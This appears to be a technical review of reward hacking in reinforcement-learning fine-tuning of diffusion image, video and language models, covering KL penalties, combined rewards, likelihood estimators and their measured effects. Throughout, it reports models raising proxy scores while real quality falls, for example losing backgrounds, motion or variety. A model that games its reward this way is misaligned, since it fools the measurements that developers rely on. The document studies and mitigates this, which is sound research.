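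A model can have the best possible proxy score and still make worse images than the reference model. A run that raises the proxy but leaves real quality unchanged doesn't count as reward hacking under this definition. The definition is hard to apply because nobody can measure $R$ directly. Researchers check scores that training didn't use, but those are proxies too. A fall in one of them may be a quirk of that score, so a fall in several is better evidence that quality has dropped.

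He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and no KL penalty. After 2,000 steps on GenEval, which tests object counts, colours and positions, the model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, the same gain that Liu and colleagues had reported. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rose slightly. But image quality fell. The score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences, dropped from 9.70 to 6.73, and three other quality scores fell as well. Images for the same prompt also became more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 21.8 to 15.6.

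### What it looks like

In a second run, He and colleagues rewarded legible text. To calculate the reward, they divided the number of character edits needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text by the length of the requested text, then subtracted the result from one. The rest of the image did not affect the reward. In 600 steps, the text score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, while the GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Given a prompt for a storefront with a word written on it, the trained model produced readable letters, but the picture was noisy and the background was blurred.

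The symptoms vary with the reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that rewards based on human preferences led to recurring styles, colours and templates. Rule-based rewards such as GenEval did more damage, causing missing backgrounds and repetitive structures. Missing backgrounds are to be expected when the score comes from an object detector, because objects are easier to detect against an empty background.

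Some cases are mild. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) also trained on GenEval, and found that CLIPScore kept rising while PickScore, a preference model, fell slightly in the later part of training. The paper attributes this to GenEval's bias towards simple, unambiguous images.

### The same symptoms without denoising

In January 2026, Hong, Kao and colleagues published the most systematic comparison of rewards, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DeepSeek's Janus-Pro at 1 and 7 billion parameters. The model is autoregressive and generates an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, so denoising can't have caused any of the study's results.

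They tested three rewards: HPS, a preference model; Grounding DINO, an object detector; and ORM, a multimodal language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt. Each reward improved its own kind of score but made others worse. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated images with objects in the wrong places. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes centred on one object, with less variety and realism. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave steadier gains, but the images were still oversaturated.

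All four set-ups also produced structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with artefacts and one without, and checked which image each reward scored higher. With ties counted as half correct, HPS was accurate 53% of the time, ORM 56% and Grounding DINO 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. ImageReward was the most accurate of eight existing rewards, at 68%.

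The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, uses an existing vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and takes the probability of the answer "no" as an extra reward. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs, though tuning on the same kind of flaw gave it an advantage.

Whether these runs meet the formal definition depends on the starting model. Hong and colleagues also tested the models on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty. The 1-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 0.278 to between 0.329 and 0.379 under the four set-ups, despite the artefacts. The 7-billion-parameter model's overall score fell from 0.469 to 0.451 under HPS, and its realism score fell from 0.547 to 0.475. Adding ArtifactReward brought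 the overall score to 0.488 and realism to 0.661.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The standard defence is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the reference model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\tilde{R}(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\tilde{R}(x) - \beta \log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

where $p$ is the trained model's distribution over images and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best $p$, define

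$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde{R}(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $\tilde{R}(x) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. For any two images $a$ and $b$ whose proxy scores differ by $\Delta = \tilde{R}(a) - \tilde{R}(b)$, the reference model's preference and the proxy's preference multiply:

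$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = e^{\Delta/\beta} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

Suppose a reference model makes flawed images 10% of the time, and the proxy scores them 1 point higher than sound ones. The odds of a flawed image start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of flawed images |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.10 |
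| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

At any finite $\beta$, the tuned model produces more flawed images than the reference model. The penalty limits this increase but does not remove its cause. It works best against flaws that the reference model almost never produces. At $\beta = 0.1$, a type of flaw that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches only 2%.

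The penalty also discourages good images that the original model rarely produces. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects, then asked it for ten. The model succeeded 1% of the time before training, 9% after training with a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, and 28% after training with no penalty.

The derivation applies to both images and text, so the trade-off also exists for language models, though developers can only approximate the penalty for diffusion models.

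Liang and colleagues concluded that the penalty mostly slows hacking, since runs with and without it looked alike once they had reached similar rewards. It appears to do more in experiments by He and colleagues, who used DiffusionNFT, a training method that needs no step probabilities. Without a penalty, the model scored 0.94 on GenEval and 5.66 on HPSv3. With a penalty and three times as many steps, it scored 0.90 on GenEval and 10.04 on HPSv3, above the reference model's 9.70. The 0.04 gap in GenEval, the proxy, is unlikely to explain so large a difference in quality.

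### Flawed rewards or repeated rewards

He and colleagues attribute hacking to the reward itself. A learned reward is reliable only on images like its training data, and a rule-based one covers only a few attributes. Yan and colleagues argue that the root cause is the common practice of repeating the final reward at every denoising step, which lets the model find shortcuts that raise the accumulated reward without improving the image. Their stage-guided method instead gives each stage of denoising its own reward. If they are right, better credit assignment should largely eliminate hacking.

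Repeating one reward over $T$ denoising steps multiplies the total by $T$, which doesn't change which images score highest. Giving every step equal credit still produces the right gradient on average, so repeating a perfect reward would slow training but wouldn't favour worse images. If the reward is flawed, assigning credit to each step more accurately could lead the model to exploit the flaw sooner.

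Reward hacking also occurs with methods that don't repeat the same reward at every step. Liang and colleagues trained a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from each noisy state, so that each step receives its own credit. Their model's images still lost their backgrounds when it was trained on GenEval alone. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a video model on a reward that scores noisy states directly, and passed the gradient through a single denoising step per update. In the run without any regularisation, the videos began to blur around training step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

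Yan and colleagues' comparison supports their method more than it supports their explanation. They trained several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to an aesthetic score of about 6, then measured FID, a distance between two sets of images (lower is better). DDPO, which repeats the same reward at every step, scored 95.2. A method with separate rewards for each step scored 74.3, so finer credit seemed to help. But DPOK, which also repeats the reward but adds a KL penalty, did better than both, at 63.3.

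The stage-guided method had the best FID, 49.4, but its late-stage reward pulls images towards the original model's output. The table gives no FID for the original model, which suggests that FID was measured against that model's images. If so, the method's low FID is partly a result of that reward.

An ablation tested how much the stages contribute. Training on PickScore alone gave an aesthetic score of 5.31, the full method gave 5.81, and a variant that used one fixed exploration reward throughout gave 5.67. The variant without stages therefore achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain on this measure.

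The repeated-reward explanation would also apply to token models, since GRPO typically gives every token of a response the same advantage. Even if it were correct, the weakness would be in a training method that both kinds of model share and would have little to do with denoising.

GRPO also makes hacking slightly worse by dividing each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. When all the images score almost the same, this turns tiny, meaningless differences into large advantages. Removing the division raised the final HPSv3 score in He and colleagues' GenEval run from 6.73 to 6.91. This recovers only a small part of the drop from 9.70, and a flawed reward remains the best explanation for the rest.

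### Differentiable rewards

Image models may have an additional weakness when developers backpropagate the reward. An image classifier can change its answer after a change in pixel values too small for a person to see. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that a reward's gradient can point towards changes of this kind, which raise the score without improving the picture. They measure a reward's sharpness as the largest drop in score that a small change $\epsilon$ to the image can cause:

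$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x) - \min_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert < \rho} r(x + \epsilon) \,\right]$$

While Stable Diffusion 1.5 was being trained on HPSv2, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, two preference models that weren't used in training. This is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that drift during training will correlate.

Their intervention is more informative. At each update, they shift the image slightly in the direction that lowers its reward and compute the gradient at the shifted image. They perturb the model's weights in a similar way, so a gain in reward has to persist under small changes to both the image and the weights.

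For AlignProp, a backpropagation method, this change raised HPSv2.1 from 24.93 to 32.02 on one prompt set. Ordinary AlignProp had lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, but with the change it rose to 21.53. The trained reward also went up, so the improvement didn't come from optimising less. The benefit was smaller for ReFL, another backpropagation method, which had already improved all three scores without it. Seventeen people also rated the images, too few for a firm conclusion.

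Text leaves less room for such invisible changes, because replacing a token is a discrete edit that a reader can see. Sampling tokens also blocks the reward's gradient. The extra risk therefore requires both continuous outputs and a differentiable reward. Hacking can still occur without the reward's gradient, as it did with Flow-GRPO, which produced noise and ripples around edges. None of these experiments compares backpropagation and policy gradients at equal scores on the same reward, so the size of the added risk is unknown.

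### Selective penalties

Since only some images have misleading rewards, He and colleagues apply the KL penalty only to suspicious ones. Their method, GARDO, ranks each image within its batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models, an aesthetic score and ImageReward. An image is suspicious if it ranks far higher on the proxy than on the other two, and GARDO penalizes roughly the 10% of images with the largest gap. It uses the other two rewards only for this check and never trains the model to raise them.

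GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one at least every 100 steps, so that the penalty doesn't hold back progress. To preserve variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps on GenEval.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
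|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.1 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO keeps the full gain on GenEval and recovers about 85% of the loss on HPSv3. It still scores slightly below the reference model on HPSv3 and PickScore, so a little hacking remains by those two measures. He and colleagues also report gains on the aesthetic score and ImageReward, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO uses both during training.

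Resetting the reference model can make reward hacking worse. Under the formula for $p^*$, if training converged between resets, each round would multiply the odds of a flawed image by $e^{1/\beta}$ again. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ would have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the share of flawed images from 10% to more than 99.9%. Real training doesn't converge within 100 steps, but over long runs GARDO's protection depends heavily on how well the check identifies bad images.

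### Combined rewards

Training on several rewards makes it harder to gain on one by sacrificing what another measures. Liang and colleagues found that adding HPS to GenEval brought back richer scenes and delayed hacking but didn't end it, and they still recommend stopping early. Training on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together also lowered the GenEval score to 0.92, from 0.98 with GenEval alone. Similarly, when He and colleagues gave text accuracy 80% of the weight and split the rest between two quality scores, the model was much slower to learn to write text.

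The way scores are combined can also cause reward hacking. *Trust Your Critic* (2026) trained an image editor on two scores, one for carrying out the instruction and one for consistency with the original image. The first formula for combining them led to severe hacking. An unedited image is perfectly consistent with the original, so a formula that lets a high consistency score offset a low instruction score can reward the editor for doing nothing. The revised formula keeps the total low whenever the instruction score is low.

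*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways of combining four rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. It counted how often an image beat the original model's on all four rewards at once, which can't be achieved by inflating a single score. A "reward soup" averages the weights of models that were each trained on one reward.

| Training | Better on all four rewards | Worse on all four rewards |
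|---|---|---|
| HP (a preference model) alone | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Weighted sum, best weights tried | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Reward soup, equal weights | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Pareto-guided method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The Pareto-guided method sets a target for each prompt by generating 50 images and keeping the Pareto front, the images that no other image matches or beats on every reward. Training then pulls the scores of new images towards that front. GPT-4o periodically inspects the output for early signs of collapse and removes the reward responsible. In these experiments, the method kept two rewards that predict human choices with about 88% accuracy and dropped CLIP and HPS, which were 60% and 73% accurate.

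Ba and colleagues blame reward hacking on the use of one global target for all prompts, when the best achievable score varies between prompts. But their global target is a constant in the loss, so it has no effect on the gradient. Ordinary training pushes every score up without limit. Their method probably helps by giving each prompt a stopping point.

The quality of the rewards seems to matter more than their number. HP alone did slightly better on the first measure than any weighted sum of all four rewards. Human judges preferred the Pareto-guided images to those from HP alone 61% of the time, to those from the original model 76% of the time, and to those from the best weighted sum 80% of the time. The weighted sum may therefore not have improved on the original model.

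### What video adds

A video model can raise its score by reducing motion. Objects that don't move stay sharp and consistent from frame to frame, so a reward based mainly on frame quality can favour nearly static clips. In one of Su and colleagues' runs on the video model Wan2.1, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps and subject consistency improved, but the dynamic degree, a measure of motion, fell from 68.1 to 27.8. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) reports that LongCat-Video's developers also saw static output under reward training and countered it by using several rewards.

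Fine-tuning can reduce motion even without a reward, so a loss of motion doesn't prove that a reward caused it. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion on real videos with no reward, and the model's dynamic degree, a measure of motion, fell from 0.67 to 0.33. FVD, the usual measure of video quality, improved at the same time because it is far more sensitive to the look of individual frames than to motion. Su and colleagues' run included ordinary training on real videos as a safeguard, and that training may account for some of the lost motion.

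Rewarding motion directly can instead degrade appearance. Ye and colleagues trained a reward to distinguish real from generated motion between neighbouring frames. Using it alone raised the motion score from 85.9 to 91.0, but appearance fell from 83.7 to 81.6 and FVD worsened from 396 to 503. Flickering textures can score well on such a reward even when no object moves properly.

They added a second reward that follows points through the whole clip, kept updating the reward models during training, and matched the noise levels of the reward and real-data losses. FVD then recovered to 402 and the appearance score to 83.6, but the motion score dropped back to 87.0 because most of its apparent gain had come from hacking.

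Video models can also get the order of events wrong. *EasyTune* (2026) describes this in models that generate human body movements. Asked for a person who squats, then stands up and moves forward, an over-trained model may produce a person moving forward while squatting. All the requested actions are there, so a reward for matching the text can still be high. The paper recommends a KL penalty and early stopping.

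Reward hacking is also harder to notice when developers score the compressed, noisy states inside the model, because nobody looks at those states. Some developers do this because decoding every video to score it takes a lot of compute. In Su and colleagues' run, the reward model scored generated states above real ones even before training began, at 0.67 against 0.55. By step 500, generated states scored 0.75 and real ones still scored 0.55.

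Their remedy, CoRe, keeps retraining the reward model on the generator's latest output alongside good and bad real videos, and also holds the generator close to real videos. The dynamic degree rose to 86.7, and the average over six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1. Motion accounts for most of that gain. Imaging quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4, about the same as in the hacked run. Retraining the reward model without holding the generator close to real videos only delayed the collapse. The average reached 83.6 after 300 steps, then fell to 73.4 by step 750.

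A fixed reward model can also resist reward hacking if its judgements are broad enough. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) compared several rewards for training a video model. With PickScore, quality soon dropped far below the original model's. With VideoAlign, a reward model built for video, quality improved at first and then declined. Quality stayed above the starting point throughout only when an unmodified vision-language model gave feedback on several aspects of the video. The paper suggests that fine-tuning a vision-language model to output a single score weakens its general understanding of video and leaves it relying on superficial cues.

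## Reward training for diffusion language models

Reward training with GRPO uses the log-probability of each text in both the importance ratio between the current and old weights and the KL penalty. An autoregressive model computes this log-probability exactly in one pass over the finished text.

For a masked diffusion model such as LLaDA, the exact probability of an output is a sum over all the orders and groupings in which the sampler could fill the positions. Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *d1* that LLaDA's developers estimated log-probabilities by averaging over 128 random maskings. That is too many for reward training, which has to store every pass to compute gradients, so most work on this problem has gone into estimates that take less compute.

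### A two-token example

Suppose "A A" and "B B" are each the right text half the time, and a masked model has learned this perfectly. When both positions are masked, the model assigns probability 0.5 to both A and B at each position. Once one position shows A, the model predicts A at the other with probability 1.

| Text | Probability, both filled in one step | Probability, filled in two steps |
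|---|---|---|
| A A | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B B | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A B | 0.25 | 0 |
| B A | 0.25 | 0 |

In one parallel step, the sampler draws the two tokens independently, so "A A" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 and half of all outputs are mismatches. In two steps, the second token depends on the first, so "A A" has a probability of 0.5 × 1. The weights are the same in both cases, so the probability of a text depends on the sampler as well as the model, and an estimate that suits one sampler can be wrong for another.

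The effect of reward training also depends on the sampler. If matching pairs earn 1 and mismatches 0, the two-step sampler already has a perfect score. The one-step sampler averages 0.5, and it can reach 1 only by always writing "A A" or always "B B", because two independent draws always agree only if neither is random. Training the one-step sampler to maximize this reward would therefore eliminate the model's variety, even though the reward has no flaw. This pressure is weaker in real samplers, which take several steps, and absent in autoregressive models.

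### One pass over a blank response

Zhao and colleagues were the first to apply policy gradients to masked diffusion language models. Their estimator replaces the whole response with masks, runs the network once and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid c) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid c', \text{all masks})$$

Here $c'$ is the prompt with some of its tokens masked at random. Each update uses a new mask, which slightly varies the prompt for the same response and reduces overfitting. Zhao and colleagues could make as many as 24 updates per batch, instead of the usual limit of about 2. Masking 10% or 30% of the prompt worked well, while masking 70% made the reward fall sharply after 3,000 steps.

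The estimate is biased. In the two-token example, it gives all four texts a probability of 0.25, including the impossible ones. *DiFFPO* (2025) attributes the error to the estimate ignoring the tokens already revealed, which the real sampler conditions on. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly criticizes the estimate for missing correlations between positions. Averaging over more prompt masks doesn't remove this error.

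Training still raised LLaDA's accuracy. With 256-token responses, it rose from 76.7% to 79.8% on GSM8K (school maths problems), from 19.5% to 31.3% on Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) and from 6.7% to 12.9% on small Sudoku puzzles. The trained models beat the original in all 12 combinations of task and response length. These scores are slightly inflated because Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and reported results from its best checkpoint. Five of six coding scores improved, but the HumanEval score with 512-token responses fell from 37.8% to 34.8%.

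### A bound from the training loss

The masked diffusion loss, with its sign reversed, is a lower bound on the log-probability of a text, known as the evidence lower bound or ELBO. An equivalent version picks the number of masks $l$ uniformly from 1 to $L$ instead of picking a noise level:

$$B_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{l,\,\tilde{y}}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i:\,\tilde{y}_i = \text{mask}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid \tilde{y}, c)\right] \le \log p_\theta(y \mid c)$$

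Here $\tilde{y}$ is the response with $l$ randomly chosen tokens masked. For "A A", one mask gives 2 × log 1 = 0, and two masks give 2 × log 0.5 = −1.39. The average is −0.69, or log 0.5, which is exactly right for the two-step sampler. But each individual estimate is noisy, because a single random masking gives either 0 or −1.39, equivalent to a probability of 1 or 0.25.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, worked out what this noise does to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of responses, one preferred ($y_w$) and one not ($y_l$), without a separate reward model. They replaced its log-probabilities with ELBOs, giving the loss $-\log \sigma(s)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

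$$s = \beta\big[B_\theta(y_w) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[B_\theta(y_l) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

The estimate of $s$ is unbiased, but the loss is nonlinear in $s$, so noise in the estimate still biases the loss. For a given pair, this bias is at most the standard deviation of the estimate, and the noise increases the variance of the loss by at most four times the variance of the estimate.

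Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation, lowers that variance by using eight maskings per response, drawing each at a different noise level, and applying the same maskings to the model and the reference. The table shows the effect on the variance of $s$ and on three benchmarks: GSM8K, IFEval (following checkable instructions) and Arena-Hard (chat).

| Training | Variance of $s$ | GSM8K | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
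|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaDA) | – | 78.6 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 masking, shared | 44.0 | 80.1 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 maskings, shared | 2.2 | 82.8 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 maskings, shared | 1.0 | 83.3 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 maskings, not shared | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

Sharing the maskings cuts the variance about a thousandfold, but it raises the GSM8K score by only 0.8 points and lowers the Arena-Hard score by 1.7. The benchmarks are much less sensitive to variance than the theory might suggest. Even the noisy versions beat the original model, and some of the gain probably comes from the 350,000 preference pairs, which include answers from stronger models.

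Researchers disagree about how tight the ELBO is. Zhu and colleagues consider the gap negligible for a well-trained model, while *GDSD* (2026) calls it non-negligible and adds that the sampler used in practice differs from the process the ELBO describes. The two claims concern different conditions, since the first applies when denoising steps are very small. With large parallel steps, the ELBO may not be a bound at all. For the text "A A", it gives 0.5, but the one-step sampler produces that text with a probability of 0.25. This objection becomes more serious as the sampler fills more tokens per pass.

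A lower bound also works better for reinforcing good responses than for discouraging bad ones. *DiPOD* (2026) writes the log-probability as the ELBO plus a nonnegative gap that depends on the weights. Training against a bad response lowers its ELBO, but this may widen the gap and leave the response as likely as before. An upper bound would avoid the problem, but for diffusion models it has to be approximated too.

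### Paired masks and whole-response bounds

DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for code from 2025, reduces the noise by using masks in pairs. One mask hides a random set of response tokens and the other hides all the rest, so every token gets exactly one score, usually with part of the response visible. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the idea to the ELBO of a whole response. For a mask $m$ that hides $l$ tokens and its complement $\bar{m}$,

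$$\hat{B}_\theta(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(m) + \ell(\bar{m})\big], \qquad \ell(m) = \frac{L+1}{l}\sum_{i \in m}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_m, c)$$

where $y_m$ is the response with the tokens in $m$ hidden, $l$ is uniform between 0 and $L$, and $\ell$ is zero when nothing is hidden. For "A A", the paired estimate has a variance of 0.24, compared with 0.48 for two independent masks drawn from the same distribution.

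*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) tested DiffuCoder's method, which scored 33.6% to 47.7% on Countdown and 21.0% to 23.6% on Sudoku, depending on the setting. Zhao and colleagues had reported 31.3% to 37.1% on Countdown and 11.0% to 18.4% on Sudoku for the one-pass estimate.

The paper's own method, GDPO, did better still on every task. *DiRL* (2025) explains that GDPO evaluates the ELBO at a few fixed noise levels $t_n$, chosen by a standard rule for numerical integration, and adds the results with fixed weights:

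$$\hat{B}_\theta(y) = \sum_{n} w_n\, \ell_\theta(y_{t_n})$$

This removes the randomness of the noise level, leaving only the choice of masked tokens random. But the integration rule introduces a small bias.

GDPO also treats the whole response as one action, whereas d1 and DiffuCoder compute a ratio for every token. GDPO's approach fits the mathematics better because the ELBO bounds the probability of a whole text and implies nothing exact about single tokens. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) adds up bounds over blocks of text and computes the blocks in parallel. It reports that this sped up the calculation by orders of magnitude, making it fast enough to train on long responses.

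For image models, the choice of likelihood estimator appears to matter more than the loss built on it. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that several policy-gradient losses gave similar GenEval scores when the estimator and sampler were fixed. Training with an ELBO and a deterministic sampler reached a GenEval score of 0.95 about 4.7 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. With a random sampler like Flow-GRPO's, training with the ELBO was only 1.24 times as fast, so most of the speed-up came from the sampler.

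### Probabilities of single steps

The alternative is to record the trajectory and use the probability of each denoising step, as DDPO and Flow-GRPO do for images. For masked diffusion, the ratio for step $k$ is a product over the positions filled at that step:

$$\rho_k = \prod_{i \text{ filled at step } k} \frac{p_\theta(x_{k+1}^i \mid x_k)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{k+1}^i \mid x_k)}$$

This formula requires no bound and reflects the sampler that produced the text. It is exact if the sampler picks positions at random. LLaDA's usual sampler picks the positions where the model is most confident, so the weights also influence which positions it fills, and the formula omits that influence.

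Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *dFlowGRPO*, extended the approach to discrete flow models, a broader family that includes both masked and random-token diffusion. In this family a token may change several times. At each position the sampler draws a guess $z$ of the clean token, and a transition rate then determines how likely the current token is to jump, and to what. The ratio becomes

$$\rho_k = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[ w_i(z)\, \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x_k)}{p_{\text{old}}(z \mid x_k)} \right]$$

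The weight $w_i(z)$ is large for guesses that make the observed change likely. The method averages over 24 guesses, all from the same network pass. With a single guess, the estimated weight is always 1, so the ratio is seriously biased because it no longer depends on what the token turned into.

Wan and colleagues trained FUDOKI, a model that represents images and text as discrete tokens. Its GenEval score rose from 61% to 93%, and its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, rose from 75.1% to 81.1%. Training with 24 guesses reached a PickScore of 22.50 in 29 hours on eight processors, while training with one guess took 38 hours to reach 22.47. A shorter test suggests that far fewer guesses would be enough, since 4 guesses scored 21.83 after 13 hours and 24 scored 21.82. Setting all the weights to 1 lowered the score to 21.55.

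Training collapsed when FUDOKI was trained on PickScore with the one-pass estimate. This shows that the estimator can fail, but the evidence comes from an image task and a model that starts from random tokens. The same estimator trained LLaDA without collapse at moderate levels of prompt masking.

Step-wise training needs a pass with gradients for every step it trains on. Wan and colleagues used 8 steps per output. A masked language model that fills one token at a time would need hundreds of steps for a long response, which is why researchers are still interested in bounds.

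### Errors in the ratio and the KL penalty

Whole-response methods compute the importance ratio from two estimated bounds, $\rho \approx \exp(\hat{B}_\theta - \hat{B}_{\text{old}})$. The exponential magnifies upward errors more than downward ones. Suppose the weights haven't changed and each bound for "A A" is estimated from one independently drawn masking. The true ratio is 1, but the estimated ratio is 1 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 0.25 a quarter of the time, an average of 1.56. If both bounds use the same masking, the estimated ratio is always 1.

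*Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves the general result that the variance of the difference between the two bounds limits both the bias and the variance that estimation adds to the GRPO objective. According to the paper, inflated ratios can also make gradients explode. Clipping limits the damage but also cuts off updates because of noise. Many methods divide the exponent by the response length, which reduces the noise, but the result is no longer the true ratio. Other methods avoid the ratio. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), AGRPO estimates the policy gradient directly by sampling denoising steps. *GDSD* trains the model to imitate an improved version of its own predictions.

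For the KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues propose averaging $\hat{B}_\theta(y) - \hat{B}_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over responses from the current model. There is no exponential here, so the noise averages out. The gap between bound and log-probability does not. Writing $g$ for that gap,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\big[B_\theta(y) - B_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[g_\theta(y) - g_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

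The estimate omits the second term, so if reward training makes the model's gap larger than the reference's, the penalty underestimates how far the model has moved.

The one-pass estimate can miss a change entirely. Suppose training leaves the predictions for the blank response at 0.5 but reverses the second step, so that the model always writes B after A and A after B. With the two-step sampler, every output is a mismatch, and the true divergence from the reference is infinite. The one-pass KL penalty is still zero, because it is computed only from the predictions for the blank response.

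The formula for the best model under a KL penalty assumes that the penalty uses the true divergence. A penalty strength that keeps an autoregressive model close to its reference may therefore let a diffusion language model drift much further. This follows from the formulas; the experiments measured variance, stability and benchmark scores, but not the size of the penalty's error in a real model. Adding up the divergences of all the denoising steps, as DPOK does for images, would be safer because the total is never smaller than the divergence between the finished texts.

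### DiffusionGemma's joint training

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a second training stage that combines sampler distillation with reinforcement learning. The current model serves as its own teacher and writes responses with a generous limit on steps. Rewards cover helpfulness, mathematics, coding and instruction following, with data adapted from Gemma 4's training. Each update trains the model to earn higher rewards and to reach the teacher's output in fewer steps. The report describes this objective only in words, so outsiders can't tell which likelihood estimate it uses, if any, or how it keeps the model near its starting point.

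The two goals interact because training lowers the entropy of the predictions, so the teacher meets its stopping rule sooner and later updates use shorter trajectories. Speed kept increasing even after the reward had levelled off. This training stage raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by 10 points. Responses also became nearly half as long, whereas reward training often lengthens the reasoning of autoregressive models.

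The report doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the distillation, so the 10 points could come from either. In the two-token example, parallel sampling becomes reliable only when the model's outputs lose their variety, and the drop in entropy is consistent with such a loss. Benchmarks that score correct answers wouldn't detect it.

The model's certainty is also an unreliable sign that a text is finished. Before this stage, when the model fell into repetition, the repeated tokens were easy to predict, so entropy collapsed and the sampler stopped early, as it would for a good answer. Rewarding low entropy alone could therefore encourage such loops, though the reward for quality presumably counteracts this. The finished model still occasionally repeats a word endlessly, which the report attributes to the small number of steps.

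### Evidence of reward hacking

There is little direct evidence of reward hacking in diffusion language models. Several runs failed because training was unstable and the reward itself fell. This happened, for example, when d1 masked too much of the prompt and when Wan and colleagues tried a version of DPO on FUDOKI.

The most suspicious text result comes from a small experiment by Wan and colleagues, who trained FS-DFM, a 1.3-billion-parameter text model, to continue film reviews for 32 tokens with a given sentiment. The reward was a classifier's probability for that sentiment plus the share of distinct words in the continuation, which they included to prevent repetition. Success at producing the requested sentiment rose from 60% to 99%, and the share of distinct words rose from 92.2% to 99.6%.

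At 99.6%, roughly one continuation in eight contains a repeated word. Ordinary English usually repeats a word like "the" or "a" within that length, so the model may have learned to avoid normal phrasing because repetition lowered its reward. The experiment did not measure fluency separately, so this is unconfirmed.

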